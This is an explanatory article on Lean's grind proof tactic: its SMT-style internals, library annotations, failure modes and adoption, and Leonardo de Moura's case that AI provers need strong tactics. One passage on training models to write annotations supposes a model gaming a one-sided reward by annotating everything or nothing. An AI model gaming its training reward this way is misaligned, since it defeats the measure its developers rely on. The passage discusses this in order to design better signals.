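# The grind tactic in Lean and Leonardo de Moura's case for built-in proof automation

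## What grind is and how it closes a goal

`grind` is an automatic proof command for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write programs, statements about those programs, and proofs. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof by computer. A proof in Lean starts from a goal, which is the statement still to prove, and the user issues commands called tactics, each of which carries out one or more steps. The tactic `simp`, for example, simplifies a goal using a database of known equations, while `grind` tries to prove the whole goal. Every successful tactic proof yields a proof term, the complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. Users have to trust only the kernel, because it rejects any incorrect proof that a bug in a tactic produces.

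The methods inside grind come from SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers. An SMT solver takes a set of logical constraints, for instance over integers or arrays, and tries to determine whether any values satisfy all of them. To prove a statement, a user gives the solver the statement's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the statement holds. The solver combines a search through true-or-false cases with a separate procedure for each theory.

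Leonardo de Moura is the main architect of Lean and of the SMT solvers Z3 and Yices 1, according to the Simons Foundation's *Leonardo de Moura, Ph.D*. He worked on Z3 from 2006 and started Lean in 2013, at Microsoft Research, partly because Z3 proofs were brittle. People verifying software with Z3 found that a small, apparently irrelevant edit could break a proof, and they had few ways to guide the solver back to one. *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*, a Stanford lecture by de Moura (2026), helps explain why. Z3 may generate millions of instances of general facts on a simple problem whose proof needs only a handful, so the search depends a good deal on luck.

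grind brings the solver's methods into Lean itself. In his slides, de Moura (2025), in *The grind Tactic*, credits the mathematician Kim Morrison as co-developer and dates the release to mid-August 2025, with Lean 4.22. Their system description, *grind: An SMT-inspired tactic for Lean 4*, appeared in the Springer proceedings of IJCAR 2026, a conference on automated reasoning that met in Lisbon that July.

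*crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) divides Lean's automation into tactics that work directly on Lean expressions, including grind, and tactics that translate the goal for an external SMT solver. The translating tactics benefit from decades of solver engineering, but only for the parts of Lean that the translation covers. grind needs no translation or external program, but it can use only the procedures that someone has implemented in Lean.

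### Why SMT methods do not carry over directly

Lean's logic is dependent type theory, in which the type of an expression can mention particular values. This makes Lean very expressive, but it also makes it harder to replace a term with an equal one, which is the most basic step in automated reasoning.

De Moura gives the example of an array access. To read element 2 + i - 1 of an array, a Lean program can supply the array, the index and a proof h that the index is in bounds (2 + i - 1 < size). Simplifying the index to i + 1 produces an expression that doesn't type-check, because h is still a proof about 2 + i - 1, even though Lean can easily prove that the two indices are equal. SMT solvers don't have this problem because their array reads carry no proofs. To solve it, Lean generates a custom congruence theorem for the function. The theorem changes the index and converts h into a proof about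 the new index in the same step.

Suppose v is a vector of length n and w is a vector of length m, where the length is part of each vector's type. Even if n = m is provable, Lean may reject "v = w" as ill-formed, because ordinary equality needs the same type on both sides. Selsam and de Moura addressed this problem years before grind, in *Congruence Closure in Intensional Type Theory* (2017). The paper uses heterogeneous equality, a relation that can hold between terms of different types, to define a notion of congruence for all dependently typed functions, and gives an efficient procedure for applying it. They hoped the procedure would become the foundation of a robust prover for type theory, as congruence closure had for SMT solvers, and wrote that they were already building one for Lean. An earlier Lean tactic, `cc`, is based on the same work, according to the documentation page *Congruence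 closure*, and grind is a later and much larger descendant.

Type classes cause a different problem. They let one symbol, such as the multiplication sign, stand for multiplication in many structures. Each use of the symbol has a hidden argument, called an instance, that specifies which multiplication is meant. Mathlib, the community's main library of formalized mathematics, has about 1,500 classes and 20,000 instances by de Moura's count. Lean can reach the same multiplication by several routes through these classes and instances, so two products can look identical on screen but have different hidden arguments, and a naive equality procedure would treat them as unrelated.

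grind settles this in a preliminary pass, before the equality reasoning starts. Lean's documentation for that pass classes types, proofs and instances as supporting elements, which congruence closure leaves out of account. The pass compares two types or instances only if they sit in the same argument position of two applications of the same function. Such comparisons can be expensive, and this rule keeps their number down.

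### From the goal to the E-graph

Every grind proof is a proof by contradiction, according to The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic*. The tactic first negates the goal and treats the result like any other hypothesis. It then tries to show that the hypotheses can't all be true together.

Preprocessing then puts the facts into a standard form. It normalizes expressions, makes the hidden instances uniform, pulls out proofs inside terms (such as h in the array access) and stores identical subterms only once. grind then enters each term in the E-graph, a data structure that groups equal terms into classes. It also enters propositions, placing true ones in the same class as the constant True and false ones in the same class as False, so the E-graph records both which terms are equal and which facts hold.

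Congruence closure keeps these classes up to date. Whenever a = b, it concludes that f a = f b, and it repeats this until nothing new follows. One example has the hypotheses f(f(f a)) = a and f(f(f(f(f a)))) = a and the goal f a = a. In shorthand borrowed from University of Washington lecture notes, f³a means three applications of f to a. The example involves six terms, from a to f⁵a, and each starts in its own class.

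| Merge | Reason | Classes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| f³a with a | first hypothesis | {a, f³a}, {fa}, {f²a}, {f⁴a}, {f⁵a} |
| f⁴a with fa | apply f to f³a = a | {a, f³a}, {fa, f⁴a}, {f²a}, {f⁵a} |
| f⁵a with f²a | apply f to f⁴a = fa | {a, f³a}, {fa, f⁴a}, {f²a, f⁵a} |
| f⁵a with a | second hypothesis | {a, f²a, f³a, f⁵a}, {fa, f⁴a} |
| f³a with fa | apply f to f²a = a | all six terms together |

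Now fa and a are in the same class, so the proposition "fa = a" is true. The negated goal had put that proposition in the class of False, so True and False are now in the same class, and the goal closes. The goal also closes if two different constructors of a data type, such as `none` and `some 1`, land in one class.

Congruence closure always stops because it relates only terms that are already in the E-graph. Six terms, for example, allow at most five merges. Rossel (2025) ran into a consequence of this restriction in *grind check for equivalence*, a thread on Lean's chat server. Given a = b and a goal that mentions f a, grind never records f a = f b, because f b doesn't occur anywhere and so has no entry. The E-graph therefore holds fewer equalities than its contents imply, though this usually does no harm.

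Congruence closure in SMT solvers traditionally treats functions as fixed symbols. A later Lean release added the option `funCC`, which lets `grind` also track equalities between functions, so it can derive `f a b = g b` from `f a = g`. The option is on by default, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference.

Constraint propagation runs alongside congruence closure and handles the logical connectives. If "p and q" joins the class of True, so do p and q. If "p or q" is true and p is false, q becomes true. grind also adds new facts by E-matching, which finds instances of library theorems that fit the terms in the E-graph.

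### The integer solver

The grind tactic has theory solvers, each covering one domain, to establish facts that equality reasoning can't, such as that a number is too large. The solver for linear integer arithmetic accepts equations, disequalities, inequalities and divisibility statements about linear polynomials.

The linear integer arithmetic solver was originally called `cutsat`. An older chapter of The Lean Language Reference, *Linear Integer Arithmetic Solver*, traces its design to *Cutting to the Chase*, a paper de Moura wrote with Dejan Jovanović. The current chapter no longer uses the name `cutsat`, and the command that runs the solver in grind's interactive mode is `lia`. The old name remains in Lean's source code, and de Moura was still using it in his February 2026 lecture.

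A standard test for such a solver is the pair of constraints 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and -10 ≤ 7x - 9y ≤ 4. They have many real solutions, such as x = y = 1.5, which gives 36 and -3, but grind proves that they have no integer solutions.

The solver is model-based, meaning it tries to build a solution one variable at a time. Suppose it tries x = 1 first, though a real run may take the variables in another order. The first constraint then requires 13y ≥ 16 and the second requires 9y ≤ 17, so y must lie between about 1.23 and 1.89, a range that contains no integer. The solver then adds a constraint that accounts for the failure, using a rule from Cooper's algorithm, a classical method for integer arithmetic. Simply discarding x = 1 and trying another value would be a poor strategy in general, because a variable may have infinitely many candidate values.

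The rule starts from the two clashing constraints, 13y ≥ 27 - 11x and 9y ≤ 7x + 10. If any integer y satisfies both, then so does the smallest integer that satisfies the first. For that y, 13y = 27 - 11x + k for some integer k from 0 to 12, so 13 must divide 27 - 11x + k. Substituting into the second constraint gives 190x ≥ 113 + 9k. The new constraint, which no longer involves y, is that both conditions hold for at least one of the thirteen values of k. At x = 1, only k = 10 passes the divisibility test, and 190 ≥ 203 is false, so the new constraint rules out x = 1 and any other value of x that fails for the same reason.

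When x = 2, the other two bounds put y between about 1.11 and 1.77, so y cannot be an integer. Every real solution has x between roughly 0.6 and 2.4, so there is no other integer value of x to check.

The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* describes the solver as complete for linear integer arithmetic. The solver also handles natural numbers, bounded types and machine integers by rewriting them as integers. It accepts a nonlinear term such as x · x but treats it as another unknown, without using any facts about squares.

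### Rings and linear orders

The ring solver handles polynomial equations in any structure that Lean can identify as a commutative ring, where addition, subtraction and multiplication obey the usual laws. It uses the Gröbner basis method, which combines pairs of equations so that their leading terms cancel, keeps whatever is left as a new equation, and repeats until no pair gives anything new.

One of de Moura's examples, over 16-bit machine words, is small enough to follow by hand. The hypotheses are x²y = 1 and xy² = y, and the goal is yx = 1. Multiplying the first equation by y gives x²y² = y, and multiplying the second by x gives x²y² = xy, so xy = y. Replacing xy with y twice reduces x²y to y, so the first hypothesis becomes y = 1. Since xy = y, yx is also 1.

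The solver takes its laws from type classes, so it can use facts about particular structures without extra code. For example, eight-bit words form a ring in which 256 equals 0. The product (x - 16)(x + 16) is x² - 256, so over those words it equals x², and grind proves this with no theory of bit-vectors. De Moura also reports that grind takes milliseconds to handle an algebraic constraint from a classification of quantum SO(3) categories in a paper Morrison co-wrote.

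A separate linear arithmetic solver handles ordered structures other than the integers. From x ≤ 2y and y < z, it derives x < 2z by doubling the second inequality and combining it with the first. The structure essentially needs only addition, multiplication by integers and a compatible order, which can be partial or total. In his slides, de Moura connects this generality to a request from the mathematician Terence Tao, who wanted to work with ordered vector spaces to manipulate asymptotic orders.

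### How the solvers cooperate

Many goals need more than one of these solvers. In de Moura's showcase example, a, b and c are elements of a commutative ring, and f is an arbitrary function from the ring to the natural numbers. The hypotheses are a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7. The goal is to prove that f(a⁴ + b⁴) + f(9 - c⁴) is not 1.

The ring solver's part is to show that the fourth powers sum to 9. By hand, write q for ab + bc + ca and r for abc. Squaring the first hypothesis gives 9 = 5 + 2q, so 2q = 4. The standard identity for cubes gives 7 = 15 - 3q + 3r, so 3r = 3q - 8. The corresponding identity for fourth powers is

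a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 3 · 7 - 5q + 3r = 21 - 5q + (3q - 8) = 13 - 2q = 9.

No step uses division, so the result holds in every commutative ring. The solver finds the result by mechanical cancellation, so nobody has to think of q and r, and it adds the equality a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 - c⁴ to the E-graph.

Because the arguments of f are now equal, congruence closure puts f(a⁴ + b⁴) and f(9 - c⁴) in the same class. Neither arithmetic solver could make this step, since both treat an application of f as an opaque quantity. The integer solver already has the negated goal in the form u + v = 1, where u and v stand for the two applications. Once it receives u = v, the constraint becomes 2u = 1, which no integer satisfies.

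The parts of grind exchange information through the E-graph. According to Lean's documentation of the internals, each class has slots that link it to the solvers. When grind merges two classes that both have an entry for the integer solver, it passes the equality to that solver, and it does the same for the ring solver. The solvers don't need to exchange information directly, which makes it easier to add a new one. De Moura and Morrison wrote the built-in solvers against the same plug-in interface that users have.

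Passing equalities along isn't always enough. Suppose x is an integer between 1 and 2, and f x differs from both f 1 and f 2. This is contradictory, but neither x = 1 nor x = 2 follows from the bounds, so there is no equality to pass. In such cases grind can use model-based theory combination, a technique from the SMT literature that uses the integer solver's trial solution as a hint. If that solution sets x to 1, grind can split the proof on whether x = 1. In the first branch, congruence closure gives f x = f 1, a contradiction. In the second, x must be 2, so congruence closure gives f x = f 2, which is also a contradiction.

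This is one source of case splits. Others are disjunctions and conditional expressions, wherever propagation alone leaves more than one possibility open. Splitting is the slow part, since twenty independent two-way splits can produce about a million branches. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) describe grind's choice of where to split as a hand-tuned heuristic, which they found hard to improve on by prediction. They trained four models on features of the candidate splits, and none beat random choice at picking the right one, because you can only see whether a split makes the search explode at run time.

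As de Moura notes, grind's overall design resembles DPLL(T), the architecture of most SMT solvers, in which a search engine for true-or-false cases drives a set of theory solvers. Both have backjumping, which lets the search skip alternatives that played no part in a contradiction. But his comparison lists conflict analysis, which lets an SMT solver derive a general constraint from each failed branch, only for DPLL(T). Philip Zucker, who writes about both kinds of solver, described grind as roughly an SMT solver without the SAT part, meaning the true-or-false search. That seems a fair summary of its strengths. For puzzles that need thousands or millions of case splits, the Lean manual recommends another tactic, `bv_decide`, which sends the problem to a dedicated SAT solver.

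### From contradiction to proof term

Once every branch has ended in a contradiction, grind builds a proof term. Each merge in the E-graph is justified by a hypothesis, a solver's result or a congruence step. During the search, grind records only a placeholder for each congruence step and constructs the actual proof later. Lean's documentation calls these delayed congruence proofs. In the f(f(f a)) example, the term would chain the two hypotheses with the congruence steps from the table to obtain f a = a, then apply the negated goal to it. If the search split into cases, the term joins the branches with an ordinary proof by cases.

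The kernel then checks the term without repeating the search. The check doesn't depend on why the integer solver tried x = 1 or how the ring solver found its combination of equations. Confirming that the combination works takes only routine algebra, however long the solver took to find it.

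## Preparing a library for grind and dealing with failures

Congruence closure and the theory solvers work on facts that grind already has. Most proofs also need general theorems, such as those about lists or maps, which grind instantiates by E-matching. So how well grind works on a library depends a good deal on which theorems the library's developers have marked, and how.

### How E-matching finds a theorem

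One of de Moura's examples has two functions, f and g, and a theorem that f (g x) = x for every x. Marking the theorem `[grind =]` makes its left-hand side, f (g x), the pattern that `grind` looks for. The goal is to prove b = c from the hypotheses f a = b and a = g c.

No term in this problem has the form f (g ...), so a search that only compared symbols would find no match. But the second hypothesis puts a and g c in the same E-graph class. When E-matching reaches f a, it finds g c in the class of the argument a and accepts f a as a match with x = c. grind then adds the instance f (g c) = c. Since g c = a, congruence closure puts f (g c) in the class of f a, which already contains b. Now b and c are in the same class, which contradicts the negated goal.

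The instance introduced a term, f (g c), that wasn't in the problem. Unlike congruence closure, E-matching creates terms, and each new term can match more patterns, so grind limits the process. By default it runs five rounds of E-matching. It also gives each term a generation number, one higher than that of the terms that produced it, and stops at generation 8.

### Choosing a pattern

Three annotations cover most theorems.

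| Annotation | Source of the pattern | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| `[grind =]` | left-hand side of the equation in the conclusion | equations that simplify something, such as f (g x) = x |
| `[grind →]` | the theorem's hypotheses | drawing consequences from known facts |
| `[grind ←]` | the theorem's conclusion | theorems worth trying when the goal has that form |

If a relation R is transitive, R x y and R y z together imply R x z. Tagging this theorem with `[grind →]` gives it a pattern with two parts, R x y and R y z, and grind uses the theorem only when it has found both. From R a b, R b c and R c d, it derives R a c and then R a d. Lean reports an error if someone tags the theorem with `[grind ←]` instead, because the conclusion R x z doesn't determine y. `[grind ←]` suits a theorem such as "if a relation holds pairwise in a list, it holds pairwise in the list's tail", whose conclusion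 determines both the relation and the list.

Authors can also choose a pattern by hand with the `grind_pattern` command. The Lean Language Reference's *E‑matching* advises them to inspect the pattern an annotation selects. Adding a question mark, as in `[grind? →]`, displays that pattern.

A pattern can be too strict. Suppose again that f (g x) = x, and the problem is to prove b = c from g b = a and g c = a. The theorem gives f (g b) = b and f (g c) = c, and since g b and g c both equal a, b = c follows. But f doesn't occur in the problem, so the pattern f (g x) never matches and grind fails. With the shorter pattern g x, grind adds both instances and succeeds, but it also adds an instance for every g term in every problem, even when f is irrelevant.

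The theorem s x = s (x + 1), where s is a function that is always 0, illustrates the opposite mistake. Its pattern is s x, so when a problem contains s 0, grind produces s 1, which also matches and produces s 2, and so on until grind reaches its limit on rounds. If that limit is 20, grind stops at s 8 because it reaches its limit on generations first.

Two sensible theorems can together have the same effect as that one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.26.0* (2025) gives an example with array slices. One theorem states that any slice of an empty array is empty, and the other combines a slice of a slice into a single slice. By the first theorem, the empty array is in the same class as a slice of itself, so every slice of the empty array also counts as a slice of a slice. The second theorem then applies and produces another slice of the empty array with new bounds, and this repeats without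 end. Adding a condition to the second theorem's pattern to exclude the empty array stops the loop, and grind then generates only one instance. The same release added the `#grind_lint` command, which tests annotated theorems for this kind of growth.

Even patterns that don't cause endless instantiation can match too often. For a function f that preserves order, the theorem "if x ≤ y then f x ≤ f y" needs a pattern with two parts, f x and f y, and ten such terms make a hundred ordered pairs. A later release lets library authors add a guard, so that grind uses the theorem on a pair only after it has established x ≤ y, as The Lean Language Reference explains.

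The Lean Language Reference's *Annotating Libraries for grind* recommends annotating conservatively, marking a theorem only if `grind` should always use it once the pattern matches. Many existing `simp` theorems should also have the `[grind =]` attribute. Equations with an "if" on the right-hand side usually aren't made `simp` rules, but they work well with `grind` because it can split on the condition.

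### The if-normalization challenge

De Moura showcases an annotated library with a verification challenge from Leino, Merz and Shankar. The task is to write a function that normalizes any expression built from true, false, variables and if-then-else, and to prove that the result is in normal form and has the same meaning as the original. In the normal form, no condition is a constant or another if-expression, no "if" has two identical branches, and no path tests the same variable twice.

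The solution in The Lean Language Reference's *Bigger Examples* takes its function from an earlier one by Chris Hughes. The function carries a map of the variables it has already tested. When a condition is itself an if-expression, it rearranges

if (if a then b else c) then t else e

into

if a then (if b then t else e) else (if c then t else e).

This copies t and e, so the expression can grow, and Lean won't accept the function until someone shows that it terminates. The solution defines the size of an if-expression as twice the size of its condition, plus the size of its larger branch, plus 1. If a, b and c also stand for their sizes, and m for the size of the larger of t and e, the rearrangement reduces the size from 4a + 2max(b, c) + m + 3 to 2a + 2max(b, c) + m + 2. The size falls every time, so the function must terminate.

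After that, the whole correctness proof is `fun_induction normalize with grind +locals`. The `fun_induction normalize` part creates one goal for each case of the function and adds the hypothesis that the theorem holds for the recursive calls. Then grind closes every goal, using `+locals` to unfold the definitions in the file.

Wojciech Nawrocki's earlier Lean solution took about 300 lines, but he used little automation, so the comparison somewhat overstates grind's advantage. Hughes needed only about 15 lines of manual proof and left the rest to Aesop, another automatic tactic. The one-line figure also leaves out some human work. Somebody had to find the size measure and add a property that the challenge doesn't require, namely that variables in the map never appear in the result. Without it, nothing would guarantee that a variable tested at the top of an expression doesn't reappear in a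 branch.

For anyone maintaining verified code, I think the more interesting result is that the proof can still work after the program changes. The original function stores its assignments in a hash map, and if a programmer replaces this with a tree map, the proof works without any edit. It also works with three different ways of stating that a variable isn't in the map. De Moura attributes this to grind reasoning about meaning instead of surface syntax. That is part of the reason, but as The Lean Language Reference points out, the swap also relies on annotations that the standard library already has for both kinds of map. A programmer who switched to a data structure without them would have to add them first.

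### What to do when grind fails

When grind fails, it can report the state in which it got stuck, including the facts it had, the classes of equal terms, the theorems it used and how often, any limits it reached, and values that satisfy the arithmetic constraints. If it prints only that it failed, the option `+verbose` shows the details.

The first thing to check after a failure is whether the goal is true. In one of de Moura's examples, a program writes to an array at position i₁ and then at position i₂, and the goal is that the value at position j hasn't changed. The hypotheses include i₁ ≠ j. grind fails, and its report shows the trial values i₁ = 0, i₂ = 1 and j = 1, so the second write is to position j. The user has forgotten the hypothesis i₂ ≠ j, and no annotation would help. Such trial values may not be a real counterexample, because they satisfy only the arithmetic constraints and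 other facts may rule them out.

If grind fails on a true goal, a theorem may be missing. For example, grind can't get from `double (n + 5) = double (k - 3)` to `n + 8 = k` without a theorem stating that `double` never gives the same result for two different numbers. The user can annotate the theorem or pass it to a single call. Sometimes grind has the right theorem but runs out of rounds. One proof about a list of 20 numbers needs 12 instances of a theorem, but the default limits allow only five, so the user has to raise the limits.

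Adding theorems indiscriminately can make grind fail on problems it would otherwise solve. Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,484 problems from Numina, a collection of competition mathematics, by giving grind the theorems known to be relevant to each problem. It solved 27 new problems but lost 20 of the 76 it had solved without help, because the extra theorems triggered too much E-matching. Running plain grind first and adding theorems only on a retry keeps the gains and avoids the losses. This matters for the option `+suggestions`, which picks theorems automatically. Wang and colleagues also found that most failures occurred because the proof needed an idea, such as an intermediate step, that no list of theorems supplies. In such cases the user can state the intermediate fact with `have`, prove it, and call grind again.

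Users can take a closer look with grind's interactive mode, which starts with `grind =>`. Lean's *Init.Grind.Interactive* documents commands that display the equal terms or the available case splits, use a chosen theorem, make a chosen split, or run a single solver. For instance, to prove (cos x + sin x)² = 2 cos x sin x + 1, a user can tell grind to add the identity cos² x + sin² x = 1 and then run the ring solver. The command `finish?` searches for the rest of a proof and writes out the steps. If it can't finish, it leaves placeholders where it got stuck.

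### When another tool is better

The Lean Language Reference's *What grind is not* mentions graph colouring and a 200-variable Sudoku among the goals that need too many case splits for grind. The SAT-based `bv_decide` suits Boolean and bit-level problems like these, and it checks the SAT solver's certificate inside Lean. De Moura uses it to prove that a well-known sequence of shifts and masks counts the 1-bits in a 32-bit word.

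The choice between grind and `bv_decide` has become less strict. Since September 2026, users have been able to call `bv_decide` from grind's interactive mode, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Its example assumes that d is the bitwise "or" of a and b and that the top two bits of g(d) are 0. The goal is to prove that one of those bits is 0 in g(a or b). On its own, `bv_decide` treats the two g terms as unrelated and reports a false counterexample. Inside grind, congruence closure has already established that they are equal, so the SAT solver gets the right problem.

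`lean-smt` is the better option for goals that need heavy case analysis across several theories. It translates the goal for the SMT solver cvc5 and rebuilds cvc5's proof in Lean. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the translation can't cover all of Lean's logic, and that the tactic could rebuild about 200 of cvc5's more than 662 kinds of proof step. It leaves any other step for the user to prove.

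The ring solver in grind handles nonlinear equations such as xy = yx, but grind is still weak on nonlinear inequalities. In *Grind*, a chat thread started by Spitters (2025), another user reported that grind couldn't show that k² ≤ 100 for natural numbers k < 8. Other tactics can prove this by checking the eight values one by one. Morrison replied that grind wasn't yet meant to solve such problems, and that when it did, it would do so without trying cases, so that it could also handle k < 2¹⁰⁰⁰. In February 2026, de Moura still listed this as future work. One technique he named is interval propagation, which would go directly from 0 ≤ k ≤ 7 to 0 ≤ k² ≤ 49. Even x² ≥ 0 over the integers needs special handling for now, though `lean-smt` can prove it.

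Users who need a theory that grind lacks could in principle write a solver for it. But in *Kim Morrison*, a chat thread about a conference talk, Morrison (2026) told one such user that grind's internals had changed too often for it to offer a stable interface.

### How much better case splitting would help

When a proof times out, grind may have split on the wrong fact. To measure how often this happens, Wang and colleagues went back to decisions where grind had several possible splits, forced each one in turn, and reran the rest of the proof. In 675 of these decisions, grind's own choice led to a timeout. Another available split would have closed the goal in 97 of them (14%), but changing that one choice wouldn't have been enough in the rest.

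For those 97 decisions, picking an alternative at random worked 57% of the time, while the four learned policies worked 30% to 53% of the time. Trying the splits did work. Their lookahead procedure copies the goal, makes a split in the copy and runs grind for a limited number of steps. If grind proves the copy, it commits to the split.

They then ran this on the 44 theorems whose proofs had contained such a decision. Ordinary grind solved 39. With lookahead always on, it solved 42, gaining five and losing two. With lookahead only after a failure, it solved all 44. They had selected these theorems because lookahead might help, so the improvement from 39 to 44 is weak evidence about proofs in general. As with extra theorems, it makes sense to add lookahead only when the ordinary search fails.

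### Do grind proofs break?

grind is heuristic, like Z3, whose brittle proofs helped persuade de Moura to start Lean. Its success can depend on search limits, the order of case splits, and every annotation in the libraries a file imports. An update can therefore break a proof that used to work, and someone then has to repair it.

In November 2025, for example, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.25.0* (2025) described a new rule for choosing patterns, which affects `[grind →]` and `[grind ←]`. For a theorem that concludes f (g x) = x, `[grind ←]` used to select the small pattern g x and now selects f (g x). The choice of pattern can decide whether a proof succeeds, as the earlier example with g b and g c showed. The developers kept an option that restores the old rule.

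Their more general answer is `grind?`, which runs the search once and writes out a script of the steps that worked. The script names the theorems to use and identifies each case split by a short code computed from the term. It doesn't depend on the library's annotations, so a new annotation elsewhere can't affect it. According to Lean's documentation, the search doesn't validate a script while generating it, so `grind?` replays the script before offering it to the user. Lean 4.26 fixed several bugs that had stopped scripts from replaying.

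I think these scripts lose some of what made the if-normalization proof attractive. A script generated for a program that uses a hash map can name theorems about hash maps, so it would presumably fail if the programmer switched to a tree map, whereas a plain call to grind would find the corresponding theorems. Scripts protect a proof against changes in Lean and its libraries, but a plain call is more likely to keep working when the user's own code changes. Users who expect both kinds of change may want to keep the plain call and regenerate a script when needed.

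The evidence from practice is anecdotal. In Morrison's thread, Ryan McCorvie asked whether changes to grind could break existing proofs. Chris Henson replied that they occasionally do, but in his experience the problem was relatively limited. It had happened to him a few times, often because he had pushed grind to the limit of what it could reasonably infer, and he usually caught it while testing against nightly versions of Lean. Another participant asked whether replacing older proofs with grind slows down Mathlib's build, but got no answer in that thread.

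### Adoption

People use grind despite these problems. In February 2026, six months after the release, de Moura counted about 3,400 uses in Mathlib, where it shortened proofs by an average of 28% in lines of code. He also reported about 500 uses each in CSLib (a Lean library for computer science), the Prime Number Theorem project and Terence Tao's *Analysis I*. The 28% probably compares proofs before and after they were rewritten with grind. If so, it leaves out proofs where grind failed or saved nothing, and the whole library would likely shrink by less.

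## Why de Moura says AI provers need stronger tactics

De Moura thinks tactics matter more as AI does more of the proving, even though language models can now write thousands of lines of Lean proof with little human help. He makes the argument most fully in his February 2026 essay *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, and has made parts of it in talks since September 2025.

### Tactics as moves in a game

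Lean users often compare proving a theorem to playing a game in which the board shows the hypotheses and the goal, and each tactic is a move. With only basic moves, such as applying one lemma or rewriting one term, a prover needs a long sequence for even routine reasoning. A strong tactic does the same work in one move. In his Stanford lecture, de Moura gives the example of closing a goal in one step instead of fifty, which makes the AI's search tree much smaller.

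If a prover has two plausible moves at each of fifty steps, there are about a quadrillion possible sequences. Real provers don't try them all, because Lean shows the new goal after each move and a trained model can predict which move is likely to work. But even a model that picks the right move 99% of the time gets through fifty steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

The mathematician Heather Macbeth gave a talk in April 2025, *Proofs and the tools they use*, that includes a good example of a strong move. A problem from the 1990 AIME, an American school competition, asks for the positive solution of

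1/(x² - 10x - 29) + 1/(x² - 10x - 45) - 2/(x² - 10x - 69) = 0.

Macbeth's proof clears the denominators and then uses a Gröbner basis calculation, the method behind grind's ring solver, to get (x - 13)(x + 3) = 0. By hand, substituting u for x² - 10x and clearing denominators gives (u - 37)(u - 69) = (u - 29)(u - 45). The u² terms cancel, which leaves u = 39, and x² - 10x - 39 factors as (x - 13)(x + 3). The person or model writing the proof only has to see that clearing the fractions reduces the problem to algebra.

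De Moura compares tactics like grind to a calculator. A language model can multiply two large numbers step by step, but a calculator is faster and doesn't make mistakes. He therefore wants AI to choose the overall strategy, the lemmas, the important case splits and which instances of general theorems to use. Once AI has reduced a subgoal to something like linear arithmetic or bit-vectors, a decision procedure should prove it.

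In his September 2025 slides, de Moura grants that AI could find the missing steps in a nonlinear arithmetic example, but he thinks a simple heuristic uses fewer resources and is more effective.

The same slides show that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), already worked partly this way. In one step, it chose a list of facts about rounding down and passed them to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, which did the arithmetic.

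Finally, de Moura expects compact, well-structured proofs to be better training data. This would lead to better AI provers and a more useful library, which would attract more contributors. As evidence, de Moura points out that AlphaProof, Harmonic's Aristotle and ByteDance's SEED Prover all used Lean to reach medal level at the IMO.

That is good evidence that Lean suits AI provers, but weak evidence about tactics. The three teams may have chosen Lean mainly for its library or because they could program it. All three results predate grind's general release. De Moura also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level in 2025 with informal reasoning. None of these results shows whether a model trained on short proofs does better than one trained on long proofs of the same theorems.

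### Why models bypass automation

In December 2025, in *Teaching AI to Configure Proof Automation in Lean*, de Moura reported that AI provers often write long manual proofs that a single call to a strong tactic could replace. He blamed the lack of annotations. Lean's standard library has them, but he called annotating Mathlib a monumental task, and most user libraries have none. He said most mathematicians can write proofs but not good annotations.

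De Moura proposed training models to write the annotations. With perfect annotations, he argued, a model could predict the single word `grind` instead of twenty tactic steps. For unannotated libraries, he pointed to `grind +suggestions`, which includes a simple symbolic method for guessing the relevant theorems. Users can plug in their own AI model instead. After a successful run, `grind` lists the theorems the proof used, so later runs don't require guessing.

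De Moura proposed two training signals. The first comes from hammer-bench, a tool that measures how well automation can re-prove theorems in existing libraries. An annotation is good if it lets grind prove more of them. The second comes from `#grind_lint`. Annotations are better if the annotated theorems generate fewer instances and grind still solves the same problems.

A model needs both signals, because it could annotate nearly everything if rewarded only for re-proving theorems, including theorems that set off long chains of useless instances, and could annotate nothing if rewarded only for generating few instances. Even with both, it might favour annotations that suit the library's existing theorems over annotations that users will need later. De Moura's hardest version of the task addresses this by giving the model a library it has never seen and asking for annotations as good as an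 expert's. He also asked researchers to measure how well Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 could predict annotations without special training, so the project was at an early stage.

Missing annotations are probably only part of the problem. Macbeth examined AI-generated Lean proofs from recent papers, cleaned up several by hand and found that much of one proof was irrelevant. She concluded that the model hadn't learned the full strength of two tactics it used, `linarith` and `simp`, and she saw the same problem in her other examples. `linarith` proves linear inequalities from the hypotheses and doesn't depend on grind annotations, so better annotations wouldn't have fixed those proofs.

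Macbeth's explanations have more to do with training. Developers had rewarded these systems for finding a proof, whether or not it was short. Some strong tactics were fairly new, and people rarely write proofs in the style that suits them best. One tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself with the result of its calculation, so models can't learn to use it from finished proofs. Macbeth chose her examples to criticize them, and the models are now old, so we can't infer from her talk how often current models make this mistake.

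### Did AI systems adopt grind?

In September 2025, de Moura expected AI systems to adopt grind as a key tactic "within months". In December, he predicted that AI would learn to use grind's interactive mode in a few months.

The first prediction had not come true by December, when de Moura was still describing models that bypassed automation. The best evidence for it came three months later, from an experiment he described in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026). Over one weekend, ten Claude agents built Radix, a small programming language inside Lean, and wrote proofs about it. De Moura gave each agent the role of a well-known expert, such as Xavier Leroy for verification strategy, and wrote no code himself. The agents produced about 7,400 lines of Lean with 52 fully proved theorems, including the correctness of five program optimizations.

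One of the theorems is that Radix is deterministic, meaning that the same program started in the same state always gives the same result. The proof compares two runs. If one run takes the "then" branch of an if-statement and the other takes the "else" branch, the condition must have evaluated to both true and false, and grind closes the case by finding that contradiction. When one statement follows another, the proof must first show that both runs reach the same state after the first statement. The agents handled cases like this by applying the induction hypothesis explicitly. The work was therefore split much as de Moura recommends, although the whole proof still took about 80 lines.

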